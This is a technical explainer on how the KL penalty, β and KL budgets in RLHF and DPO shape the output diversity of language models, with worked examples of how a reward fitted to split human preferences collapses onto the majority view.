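# Limiting how hard a model is optimised against a single learned reward, to preserve the diversity of its outputs

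## One reward model trained on many people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a second model on those choices to score responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. People often disagree about which response is better, but the second model gives each response a single score. If training pushes that score as high as possible, the language model ends up giving nearly everyone the answer that the largest group prefers, and its output loses much of its variety. One remedy is to leave the score unchanged and limit how hard the language model is trained to raise it. The variety this can preserve depends on how the score is derived from people's choices and what it records of their disagreement.

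### From text prediction to a learned reward

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by drawing one token after another, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call the policy.

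Pretraining, the first stage, trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then goes on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on selected prompts with good responses, so that the model learns to answer. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022, which became the standard, used 33,000 prompts for this comparison stage.

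From these choices developers fit the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. The formula also extends to choices among many responses, where the share of people who choose response y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the responses in the set.

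In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this step maximises the expected reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before the step began:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy.

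A larger penalty coefficient β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Past some point in optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called overoptimisation.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, takes the known formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective, rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This loss still contains the reference policy and β, so the KL constraint is present implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct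 Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

Training recipes have expanded since 2022. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and some developers train specialist models and combine their skills in a single model. Learning from preferences is one part of this process.

### KL divergence and entropy

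KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from P to Q is the average of ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over responses y drawn from P, and its unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Suppose a reference policy answers a question "yes" and "no" equally often, and the trained policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence from the trained policy to the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. From the reference to the trained policy, it is 0.51 nats. The RLHF penalty uses the divergence from the trained policy to the reference, often called reverse KL.

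Entropy depends on only one distribution. It is the average of −ln P(y), and it grows as the probability spreads over more responses. The even yes-or-no policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the 90-to-10 policy has 0.33. Exponentiating these numbers makes them easier to interpret. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, trace this practice to ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of species in a population. The even policy has two effective answers, while the 90-to-10 policy has about 1.4, although it still gives both.

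### What one number keeps of a disagreement

A single reward can represent a simple split in people's preferences, despite the common complaint about RLHF that one reward cannot represent people who disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a prompt with two responses, where 51% of labellers prefer one and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first response ln(51/49), or about 0.04, higher than the second. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula recovers the 51% and 49%.

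The loss happens afterwards, when the policy is optimised. Let q be the probability with which the policy gives the majority's response. The expected reward is then the reward of the minority's response plus 0.04q. This is highest at q = 1, where the minority's response never appears. Proposition 3.1 in the same paper gives the general result: for a fixed prompt, a policy that maximises expected reward with no regularisation outputs, with probability one, a response with the highest reward. The result assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent such a policy and that training reaches the exact maximum. Xiao and colleagues call it almost trivial, but it means that, even with a flawless reward model, the optimal policy always gives the majority's response, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

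In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked how close real reward models come to being flawless in this sense, using models that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' choices. They grouped pairs of responses by reward gap and compared how often people chose the higher-scoring response with how often the formula predicts they would. The two matched very well for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than predicted. So on average the gaps encoded how people chose, at least for responses like those in the training data.

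An average can hide how much annotators disagree, however. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. Reward models gave these pairs gaps much like those for pairs on which annotators agreed. Part of the cause is the common practice of reducing the annotators' labels to a majority vote before training, which makes a three-to-one pair indistinguishable from a unanimous one. But the problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual label. The 0.04 figure is therefore an idealisation. If the reward model has already exaggerated the majority's lead, limiting the later optimisation does not correct the distorted reward.

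### Spread and proportional match

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine asking a model which of four options is the best way to reduce income inequality. In a survey, 55% of people choose A, to increase the minimum wage; 20% choose B, to expand access to education and job training; 15% choose C, a universal basic income; and 10% choose D, to lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. Under the many-option formula, A's reward is 1.01 higher than B's, 1.30 higher than C's and 1.70 higher than D's. A model optimised without restraint against this reward always answers A, so it never gives the answers that the other 45% of people chose.

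These gaps depend on the formula's assumption that the people who chose C or D would split between A and B in the same 55-to-20 proportion as everyone else. If they all preferred B to A, A would win that comparison by only 55 to 45, and the gap between A and B would shrink to 0.20. First choices can therefore be inferred from pairwise margins only if the formula fits the population.

This example concerns aggregate diversity, which is the variety in all the responses a model gives across samples, prompts and users. The term comes from research on recommender systems, which distinguishes it from the variety any one user sees. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) describes a system that recommends the same five distinct items to everybody. Each list is diverse, but the system as a whole offers only five items. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out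 that the converse also occurs, when each user's list is monotonous but the lists differ from user to user. Language models can also show low aggregate diversity. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, the doctor was repeatedly a Dr. Amelia, which a reader who asked for only one story would have no reason to notice.

A developer who wants aggregate diversity still has to decide what kind. One possible goal is spread, meaning many different answers with none too dominant, which entropy measures directly. Another is proportional match, in which the model gives each answer as often as the population prefers it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this distributional pluralism. Discussions of lost diversity often conflate the two goals, and the four-option example shows why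 they should be kept separate. The table compares four policies with the survey, and its last column gives the KL divergence from each policy to the population's proportions.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Effective answers | Divergence from population (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional match | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 1.17 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
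| Order reversed | 10% | 15% | 20% | 55% | 1.17 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The uniform policy has the most spread but represents people worse than the proportional one. It gives D to a quarter of users when only a tenth of people hold that view, and it gives A less than half its real support. The reversed policy has the same entropy as the proportional one, because entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which answer has which probability, yet it represents the population badly. By the measure in the last column, it is even further from the population than a policy that always gives A. (Measured in the opposite direction, the always-A policy is infinitely far away, because it gives no probability to other answers that people hold.) Raising entropy may therefore move a policy closer to the population or further from it, and which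 of these has happened cannot be determined from entropy alone.

Sorensen and colleagues describe several difficulties with proportional match. It requires a target population, and it is unclear who that is for a general assistant with users everywhere. For many open-ended questions, there is no data on how often people give each answer. A popular but harmful opinion would also appear in proportion to its popularity, unless the developer first limits the model to reasonable answers.

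### Cases that strain the idea

When a question has one right answer, neither goal applies to the answer itself. If three people in ten hold a misconception, a policy in proportional match repeats it three times in ten. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that whether uniform output is a fault depends on the task, and they sort tasks into eight categories. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" calls for no variety. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, so a model that always names the same one is needlessly uniform. If the question is how many divisors 196 has, the answer should stay the same but the method of solution may vary. In creative writing, the relevant differences are in plot, genre or setting rather than vocabulary, and in advice they are in the views expressed. The four-option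 question belongs to the advice category, where the case for proportional match is clearest.

Using a variety of methods can matter even when a problem has only one correct answer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that has learned to use only synthetic geometry will fail however many times it tries.

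Labelling noise is harder to deal with. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset of Bai and colleagues, and suggest that much of it is random error. However, Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which doesn't measure how often the crowdworkers disagreed with each other. Still, if 37% of choices really were mistakes, a policy that matched the proportions of choices would reproduce the mistakes, while one that followed the majority would filter them out, so it would be right to optimise hard.

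The evidence on how much disagreement is error is mixed. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to such things as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For instance, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some annotators preferred a response of 356 words and others one of 53. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. But the researchers inferred these reasons themselves, so the reasons show that a sensible person could have disagreed, not that the annotators had settled views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording in front of them.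 When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Disagreement can also come from indifference. Someone who does not mind which of two synonyms appears in a sentence will choose more or less at random. Slocum and colleagues count this as randomness worth preserving, since human writers use both words and an optimised model would use one of them nearly always. But a method that works only on the reward cannot distinguish indifference from error or taste, because a 63-to-37 split gives a reward gap of 0.53 in every case. Limiting optimisation will therefore preserve the minority's response even when it is wrong.

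Finally, a model can put every view into one long answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat-trained version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions, drawing five responses to each. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and average response length rose from 37 words to 412. Average word overlap between samples rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so diversity across samples fell. But on a second set of open-ended questions, content that appeared only in the base model's responses tended to be of low quality, as judged by GPT-4. Lake and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent loss is variety that moved from across responses to within a single response.

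If a reader wants to know the range of opinion on income inequality, an answer that lists A to D may well be better than a random draw from the survey. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of publicly acceptable views. They note that it needs long answers and can create a false balance by setting a marginal view beside a dominant one, unless the answer also states how much support each has. It also helps little with tasks that call for one choice, such as writing a story or suggesting a gift. Lower aggregate diversity is therefore a warning sign, but whether it is a harm depends on what the user asked for.

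### How researchers measure variety

For a multiple-choice question, one can compute the entropy from the model's probabilities for the answers. Free text requires a substitute measure, and the usual ones work as follows.

The distinct n-grams metric is the number of different word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of sequences. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a common variant that covers sequences of one to five words and corrects for a bias from shorter outputs.

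Embedding distance: convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and take one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs.

To measure logical disagreement, Slocum and colleagues showed another language model four responses at a time and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed.

The Vendi score measures the diversity of a set of n responses. It starts from a table of the similarities between all the responses, scaled so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of those eigenvalues. It ranges from 1, when all responses are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar. Ninety copies of one response and ten of an entirely different one score about 1.4, the same as the 90-to-10 policy above.

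Jain and colleagues tested such measures against human judgement in a small study. Eleven annotators marked 105 pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not. Vocabulary diversity correlated with the majority's verdict at 0.63 and embedding diversity at 0.78, while language-model judges given the kind of difference that mattered for each task reached 0.90 or more. On questions with one right answer, the correlations for vocabulary and embedding diversity fell to 0.25 and 0.43, presumably because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

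Embedding results also depend heavily on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared 25 language models on open-ended prompts and found that different models often gave very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the baseline was responses to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that, which explains much of the reported uniformity, although some remains after a stricter comparison.

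These metrics all measure spread without using the population's proportions, so the reversed policy in the table could still score well on any of them. Testing whether a policy matches those proportions requires survey data, which exist for far fewer questions.

### Keeping the reward and optimising it less

Some approaches to this problem involve learning several rewards, fitting the model to individual users, or adding a separate score for diversity. The proposal here keeps the comparisons and the single reward model unchanged and limits the optimisation pressure, meaning how far training or selection pushes the policy towards high reward. A developer can raise β, cap the KL divergence, stop training early, or draw only a few responses and keep the highest-scoring one. A developer can also change the objective by adding an entropy term, using a divergence other than KL, or capping the reward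 at a threshold.

In the four-option example, a policy under no optimisation pressure stays at the reference, with whatever proportions pretraining and fine-tuning left, while a policy under unlimited pressure gives A to everyone. The proposal depends on there being a good level of pressure in between, but nothing so far guarantees that any level brings the policy close to 55, 20, 15 and 10.

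## The output distribution that a KL penalty aims for

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate the proportions a perfectly trained policy would give at each value of β. In the four-option example, one value of β produces 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. But that value works only if the reference policy gives the four answers equal probability, and it is 10 to 100 times larger than the values developers normally use.

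### Deriving the optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to some fixed prompt, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. With the KL divergence written out, the objective is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

r(y) − β ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y).

Now define another distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

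where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) = β ln π*(y) + β ln Z. With this substitution the objective becomes

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence from π to π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*. The result is well known, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof.

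The target distribution π* is the policy that would maximise the training objective exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that each training step follows the gradient that reduces the policy's divergence from π*, although the algorithm never computes π*. They therefore ask whether π* is diverse. If it isn't, more computing power and better optimisation will only bring the policy closer to a distribution that lacks diversity.

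### How the target treats a disagreement

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. It cancels, however, when one compares two responses:

ln [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

The last term divides the reward gap by β, so a β of 0.1 multiplies the gap by ten. The term before it keeps the reference policy's odds unchanged, whatever the value of β. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training with checkable answers, describes the outcome as sharpening what the reference policy already does often and suppressing what it does rarely.

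If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, exp(r(y)) is proportional to p(y), the share of people who choose y. The target is then proportional to π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β), a formula that Slocum and colleagues derive for two responses and then for many. The table shows the result for the four-option survey when the reference policy gives each answer 25% of the time.

| β | A | B | C | D | Effective answers | Divergence from population (nats) |
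|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 24% | 20% | 17% | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.60 |

At β = 2 the policy is more varied than the population and gives D to 17% of users, although only 10% of people chose it. At β = 0.5 the policy squares the survey proportions, which cuts D to a quarter of its share in the survey. At β = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power, so B, which 20% of people chose, appears about once in 25,000 responses, and D about once in 25 million.

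### Why β = 1 is a special case

With β = 1 the exponent is 1, and a uniform reference multiplies every proportion by the same number, so the output proportions match those in the survey. Xiao and colleagues point out that both β = 1 and a uniform reference are necessary. The result also depends on an unstated condition about units.

Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale of the rewards, and β = 1 matches the population only on that scale. If a developer rescales the scores for numerical convenience, β = 1 no longer has the same effect. Errors in the reward model can also change the scale. If the model overstates every gap between rewards by a factor of two, β = 1 gives 81, 11, 6 and 3.

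The condition on the reference is harder to meet. Suppose that the reference policy already gives the most popular answer, A, 70% of the time and the others 10% each. At β = 1 the target gives A about 90% of the time, B 5%, C 3% and D 2%. This target is 0.28 nats from the population, whereas the reference is only 0.06 nats away. In this case every smaller β makes the match worse, and the best choice is not to optimise at all.

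The target would differ from the survey even if the reference already matched it. At β = 1, the target would count public opinion twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. It would square the survey shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent and rescale them to about 81, 11, 6 and 3 percent.

A match at a given β requires a reference policy proportional to p(y)^(1 − 1/β). For β = 0.5, that policy gives A 8% of the time, B 21%, C 28% and D 43%. For β = 0.1, it gives D, the least popular answer, 97% of the time. At any β below 1, the reference policy must be biased against popular answers by this specific amount, and neither pretraining nor supervised fine-tuning is designed to produce that bias.

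### The values developers use

Slocum and colleagues say that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 in both RLHF and DPO, which raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the more popular response 99.9999% of the time.

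The penalty preserves more diversity when preferences are split almost evenly. Without it, the policy would turn a 51-to-49 split into 100 to 0. With it, the split becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, but 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a response keeps at least a tenth of the output at β = 0.1 only if at least 44.5% of people prefer it. At β = 0.01, the threshold is 49.5%. So in the usual range of β, the penalty preserves a minority's preferred response almost only when that minority is close to half.

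Some training runs use an even smaller β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting and calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, if the reference gives both equally often. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that the better response is preferred only about 52.5% of the time. They also trained a small simulated policy that chose among 100 tokens. It collapsed onto the token with the highest reward when β was small, while a large β made it cover the high-reward tokens better, though still imperfectly, and give more probability to bad ones.

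When β is small, the response with the highest reward can dominate the target even if the reference policy rarely gives it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same closed form to whole strategies for solving a problem, and derives a lower bound on the best strategy's share of the target. If the reference policy uses that strategy 1% of the time, its share of the target is at least 99% once its reward exceeds that of every other strategy by 9.2 times β. That lead is 0.92 at β = 0.1 and 0.092 at β = 0.01. The target can therefore consist almost entirely of one strategy even when the reference policy gives every strategy some probability, as it does in the paper's analysis.

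### Equal rewards, and rewards that balance the reference

When two responses have the same reward, the last term of the log-ratio formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the reference at every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where an answer that began 15 times as likely as an equally good one was still 15 times as likely after training. Lowering β makes responses that score worse than both less likely, but it doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

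Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, since every correct answer earns 1. With a learned reward, the nearest equivalent is indifference between responses, as with the two synonyms earlier. In principle, the target then preserves the reference's mixture, but a fitted reward model will rarely score two responses exactly alike, and dividing by β magnifies the difference. If it scores one synonym 0.08 higher, as it should for a 52-to-48 preference split, the target at β = 0.01 uses that word 99.97% of the time if the reference used both equally. A scoring error of the same size has the same effect, so with a small β, noise in the reward model can make the policy consistently favour one response.

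If one response has a higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference, the target makes them equally probable at exactly one value of β, which is the gap in reward divided by the gap in log reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two clusters of good answers, or modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The balancing value is 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. The target they computed at β = 0.15 favoured the mode more likely under the reference, and the one at β = 0.10 favoured the mode with the higher reward. In their account, β controls whether the policy favours answers that score well or answers that were already likely under the reference.

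The balance point concerns how evenly probability is spread, and equal probability is right only if people are evenly divided. The same reasoning applies to matching the population's proportions. For two responses, some β reproduces the population's split if the majority's response has lower odds under the reference model than in the population. If its odds under the reference are equal or higher, no finite β works. With three or more responses, a single β has to set several ratios at once, and in general it can't match them all.

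### Preference collapse inherited from the reference

The reference policy can itself reduce diversity. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. In their argument, the target distribution's odds between two responses equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward implies. If the reference policy gives one response a probability close to zero, the target's odds of that response are also close to zero for any moderate reward gap, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

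The majority's preferred response can also disappear in this way. Suppose that 30% of people prefer one response and 70% prefer its rival, but the reference policy favours the first by 99 to 1. At β = 1, the target gives the first response a probability of 98%, leaving only 2% for the one most people prefer. At β = 0.1, the reward outweighs the reference and the first response falls to 2%. A β of about 0.16 would give it 30%, matching the share of people who prefer it. A prompt with different reference odds would need a different β, but developers normally use one β for all prompts.

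Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference policies are by generating pairs of responses to each prompt and computing the relative probability of the two under fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, one response had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. The researchers suspect that response length is part of the reason. If each extra token halves a response's probability on average, a response 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

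This measurement probably overstates the problem for opinions. A view can be worded in very many ways, and the probability that a model expresses it is the sum over all of them. Two texts can therefore differ a millionfold in probability even when the model expresses the views behind them equally often. If all the wordings of a view had the same reward, the closed form would apply to views, using these summed probabilities, and the odds would be far less extreme. So the lopsided pairs, though good evidence about specific texts, are only weak evidence about the balance of views in the reference model.

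Xiao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained policies' relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's, averaged over test prompts. At β = 1, an exact optimum with a uniform reference would score 0, but Llama-2-7B scored 2.23 after standard RLHF. It scored 1.53 at β = 0.1, where the researchers divided the reward by β to get the target preferences, making them ten times sharper than the fitted ones. The lower score therefore reflects the reward's greater weight relative to the reference, and is not evidence that a weaker penalty matches the fitted preferences better. For a fixed population, the researchers calculate that the bias grows as β shrinks.

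### Whether training reaches the target

Everything so far describes an exact optimum, which real training can miss in either direction. The clearest cases come from tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, where the target is easy to describe. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged, so it is varied if the reference policy's correct answers were.

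GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The target distribution keeps the starting odds, so it can explain a preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2. Something in training must have pushed those policies away from the target.

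Dymetman proposes that collapse can occur because a model is unable to represent its target. He built an example small enough to compute exactly, with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last tokens were the same, which made 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy could see only the previous token when choosing the next one, so it could not remember the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Its entropy eventually fell to about 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the reference restricted to correct answers. Such a model can easily concentrate on one correct answer but cannot spread its probability correctly over all nine, and a small β rewards correctness above everything else. Dymetman presents this as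 a qualitative prediction for language models, not a proven result. Collapse also occurred at small β when he gave the policy enough memory to represent the target, which suggests that the path training takes is another cause.

A finite training run against a learned reward may also stop well short of the target distribution given by the closed form. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on conversations from real users and tested it on creative questions. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. The average distance between embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, so the policy had clearly changed, but its answers had not collapsed into one.

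### Does the KL penalty cause the loss or prevent it?

Papers disagree about whether the KL penalty reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias of RLHF to its KL-based regularisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the reward-maximising part of the objective and argues that the KL term only counteracts it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to their training objective and discuss them as ways of avoiding mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on very few responses.

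At any β above zero, the target gives some probability to every response the reference can give, but this guarantee is weak, because one appearance in 25 million responses satisfies it. The better argument for the penalty compares it with having none. Without a penalty, the optimal policy gives A every time. With a penalty and a uniform reference, the optimal policy has two effective answers at β = 0.5 and matches the survey at β = 1. When several answers tie for the highest reward, the unpenalised objective gives the same score to repeating one of them as to giving them all, as Dymetman notes, whereas the penalty favours the mixture closest to the reference. By this comparison, the KL penalty preserves diversity, and the collapse at β = 0.1 shows only that the penalty was too weak.

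The case against the penalty depends on splitting it into two terms. Subtracting β times the KL divergence is the same as adding β times the policy's entropy and β times the average of ln π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. The first term rewards variety and the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference, but the same β multiplies both. With a uniform reference, the second term is constant and the penalty is just an entropy bonus, so giving the terms separate weights would change nothing. Separate weights make a large difference with the 70/10/10/10 reference, where the target at β = 1 gives A 90% of the time. If the entropy bonus keeps its weight of 1 but the weight on closeness to the reference drops to 0.1, the target becomes about 60%, 18%, 13% and 9%, close to the survey. Since the entropy bonus is the same in both cases, the extra 30 points for A come entirely from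 the larger weight on closeness to a reference that already favoured A.

The criticism comes from comparing the KL penalty with two alternatives. Slocum and colleagues weight the penalty's entropy bonus and its pull towards the reference separately, and Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with an entropy-based term. Compared with these alternatives, the KL penalty loses diversity whenever the reference leans towards the popular answers. Raising β does not solve the problem, because it strengthens the pull towards the reference along with the entropy bonus. The alternatives still need enough weight on entropy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a pure entropy bonus with a small weight magnifies reward gaps exactly as a small β does, so at a weight of 0.1 it would also give A more than 99.99% of the time.

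## Setting a KL budget, and why a small one can still erase a minority view

The same β can leave two training runs at quite different KL divergences from the reference policy, so developers often control the divergence itself. A policy can stay within a small KL budget and still lose a minority view entirely. For example, it can stop expressing a view that makes up 10% of the reference's answers with a divergence of only 0.105 nats.

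### Penalties, caps and controllers

Most later work follows the method Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They subtracted β × ln(π/π_ref) from each response's reward and kept β fixed. They used the penalty as an entropy bonus, to keep the policy among texts where the reward model was valid, and to keep stories coherent and on topic. They also rescaled the reward to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses, so the β values in their code are not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

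Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore used a controller that adjusts β during training to hold a target:

error = (current KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

One experiment had a target of 8 nats. If the policy has reached 12 nats, the error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, so a fast-moving policy can go well past the target before β is large enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with such a controller in which the reward began to drop midway, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without the penalty, the same algorithm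 reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

Under a hard cap, training maximises expected reward while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed budget. The optimum has the same form as under a penalty, but β is replaced by a multiplier set so that the whole budget is used (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). Doubling every reward leaves this optimum unchanged, so the cap does not need adjusting when the reward's units change.

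A separate KL cap on each prompt ignores how closely people are divided. Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and the cap is 0.5 nats. The optimal policy then gives the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, whether people prefer it by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, because even a tiny reward gap justifies using the whole budget. A cap on the average KL over all prompts, which is what the controller approximates, applies the same multiplier to every prompt, so the policy shifts less when people are almost evenly split than when they largely agree.

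The penalty's strength can also vary by sample. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025), Fan, Wei and colleagues replaced β with a baseline minus the response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than other responses to the same prompt. For language models they set the baseline to 0.04 and clipped the advantage at ±0.04, so the coefficient ran from 0 for good responses to 0.08 for poor ones. Their diversity figures come from image generation, where the average distance between images was 5.13 with this method, 5.08 before training and 3.86 with a fixed coefficient. It is unclear whether this result would hold for contested questions, because the answers most people prefer would get little or no penalty, and the extra penalty on other answers can only act while the policy still produces them.

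### How training estimates the divergence

Developers cannot sum over every possible text, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. In the usual method, which Lambert describes, they generate a response with the policy, compute the log probability of each token under both the policy and the reference model, and subtract the second from the first. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model typically scores the finished response, while the penalty applies to each token separately.

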